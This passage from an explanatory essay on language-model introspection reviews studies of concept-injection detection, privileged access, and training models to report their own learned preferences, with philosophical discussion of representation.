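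*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found no such ability in untuned models when they were asked whether an injection had happened. Versions of Gemma 3 and OLMo that had only learned to predict text claimed injections about as often without one as with one. OLMo first detected injections reliably after training on pairs of better and worse answers. These findings are compatible with the result of Rubin and colleagues, who asked only where the change was and so presupposed that one had occurred. In Gemma, the researchers traced detection to features that normally promote the answer "no". Other features respond to many kinds of injection and suppress the "no" features. This mechanism is more elaborate than a simple push towards "yes", though nobody knows what it does in a model that receives no injections.

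### Access that an outsider lacks

A model can also be right about itself by reasoning from evidence that anyone could use. Philosophers speak of privileged access when someone knows her own states in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can usually recognise in herself without watching her own behaviour. It contrasts this with a model that correctly identified its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The randomness was visible in a sentence the model had just written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models.

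In a similar comparison, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities, which undermined the answers as evidence of introspection. Injection experiments are less open to this objection, because an observer who saw only the text would have no clue that anything had changed. But once the model begins to answer, its own writing can become a clue. The 2026 experiments in *Latent Introspection* guarded against this by having the models write nothing while an injection was active.

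### Training a model to describe itself

If a model can't report a state, researchers can train it to do so. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes how. For example, an external procedure might supply the description "city names" for a pattern that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". A language model then learns to produce such descriptions from the patterns.

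Training a model to explain patterns inside a network risks teaching it the analyst's descriptions. The training rewards agreement with an external procedure, so if that procedure has mislabelled a pattern, the model will learn the wrong label. A model can also explain patterns in a different model, so an accurate description is evidence of privileged access only if a model explains its own patterns better than an equally capable model explains them after the same training.

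Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoided this risk by never training their model on reports. They trained a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, might choose between washing machines by weighing price, noise and three other attributes. They set the importance of each attribute at random and never stated it, so the model had to learn it from examples of choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much each attribute mattered.

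| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between choices and reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both columns show correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. After 1,000 steps, the model used the preferences well but could hardly report them. After 3,000 steps, its reports were accurate, although the researchers had trained it only on more choices in between.

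Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of what the model had learned, layer by layer, to see what had changed. They found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the model could already put preferences into words, but did so using layers the preferences had not yet reached. This resembles the failures in two-step recall, where a model works out the middle step too late for the layers that could have used it. In a smaller model that normally reported its preferences badly, restricting training to the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

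Atkinson and colleagues measured how far choices and reports depended on the same parts of the network. In 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, the average similarity between the parts used for choices and those used for reports was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. This supports the view that the accurate reports came from the same stored preferences as the choices rather than from a separate set of memorised answers.

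The order of events fits Karmiloff-Smith's theory surprisingly well, since the model gave accurate reports only after it had mastered the choices. But the change itself is closer to Abrahamsen's explanation of the girl's drawings, because the preferences moved to where an existing ability could access them. Nothing suggests that the model rewrote them in a new format. The pattern may also be unusual. Smaller Qwen models learned the choices but never learned to report them accurately, and a large Gemma model reported them accurately without a delay.

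### Does training reveal access or create it?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides evidence that some training reveals an ability the model already has. The researchers trained one list of numbers and added it to the model's activity in every conversation. This raised detection of injected concepts by 75 percentage points, for concepts not used in training, without adding false alarms. Because the added numbers are always the same, they can't contain information about whether a particular conversation includes an injection. That information, and most of the machinery for using it, must already have been in the model. Removing the direction in the model's activity that promotes refusals also raised detection, from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training the model to deny having thoughts may have partly suppressed detection.

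In other cases, it is more accurate to say that training creates access to information the model already has. Rubin and colleagues' probe could locate the altered sentence long before the model could report its location. Further training added little information about the location but gave the model a way to use it in its answer. Atkinson and colleagues' model likewise had the preferences before it could report them.

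Either kind of training can also produce reports that are accurate for the wrong reason. Rubin and colleagues describe work by Tang and others in which models' accurate reports relied on signals that were only correlated with the state being reported. Training on interventions, which separate the state from those signals, reduced the problem. Accuracy on ordinary examples therefore doesn't show that a report depends on the state. To test this, a researcher has to change the state and check that the report changes with it, as she would for any other output.

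### Does a representation have to be reportable?

The evidence suggests that a state can have content for a network, and not only for the researcher, even if the network can't access that state. After 1,000 steps, Atkinson and colleagues' model already chose washing machines according to Gregor Samsa's preferences, and its choices could be wrong about them. The model couldn't list those preferences, but they were no less useful to it. The same is true of the Othello board.

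Requiring access for every representation would also lead to a regress. Suppose a state represents rain only if the system has another state that represents the first one. That second state would then need a third to represent it, and so on. Cleeremans avoids this because he uses higher-order representations to explain consciousness and accepts that states without them can still represent things.

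A network can therefore represent something without having access to that representation, but access still bears on whether a state is a representation. If a system can use a state both to choose and to report, the state has more than one use and is harder to dismiss as a mere link in a causal chain. The report is also a representation, and its content can be wrong. When Qwen guesses "apple" after researchers inject a different concept, the injected state may still represent that concept, while the report misrepresents the state.

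Even a truthful report would not settle what a state represents. If a language model that could play Othello reported that it kept track of which discs were black, researchers would still have to test whether the state tracked colour or ownership.
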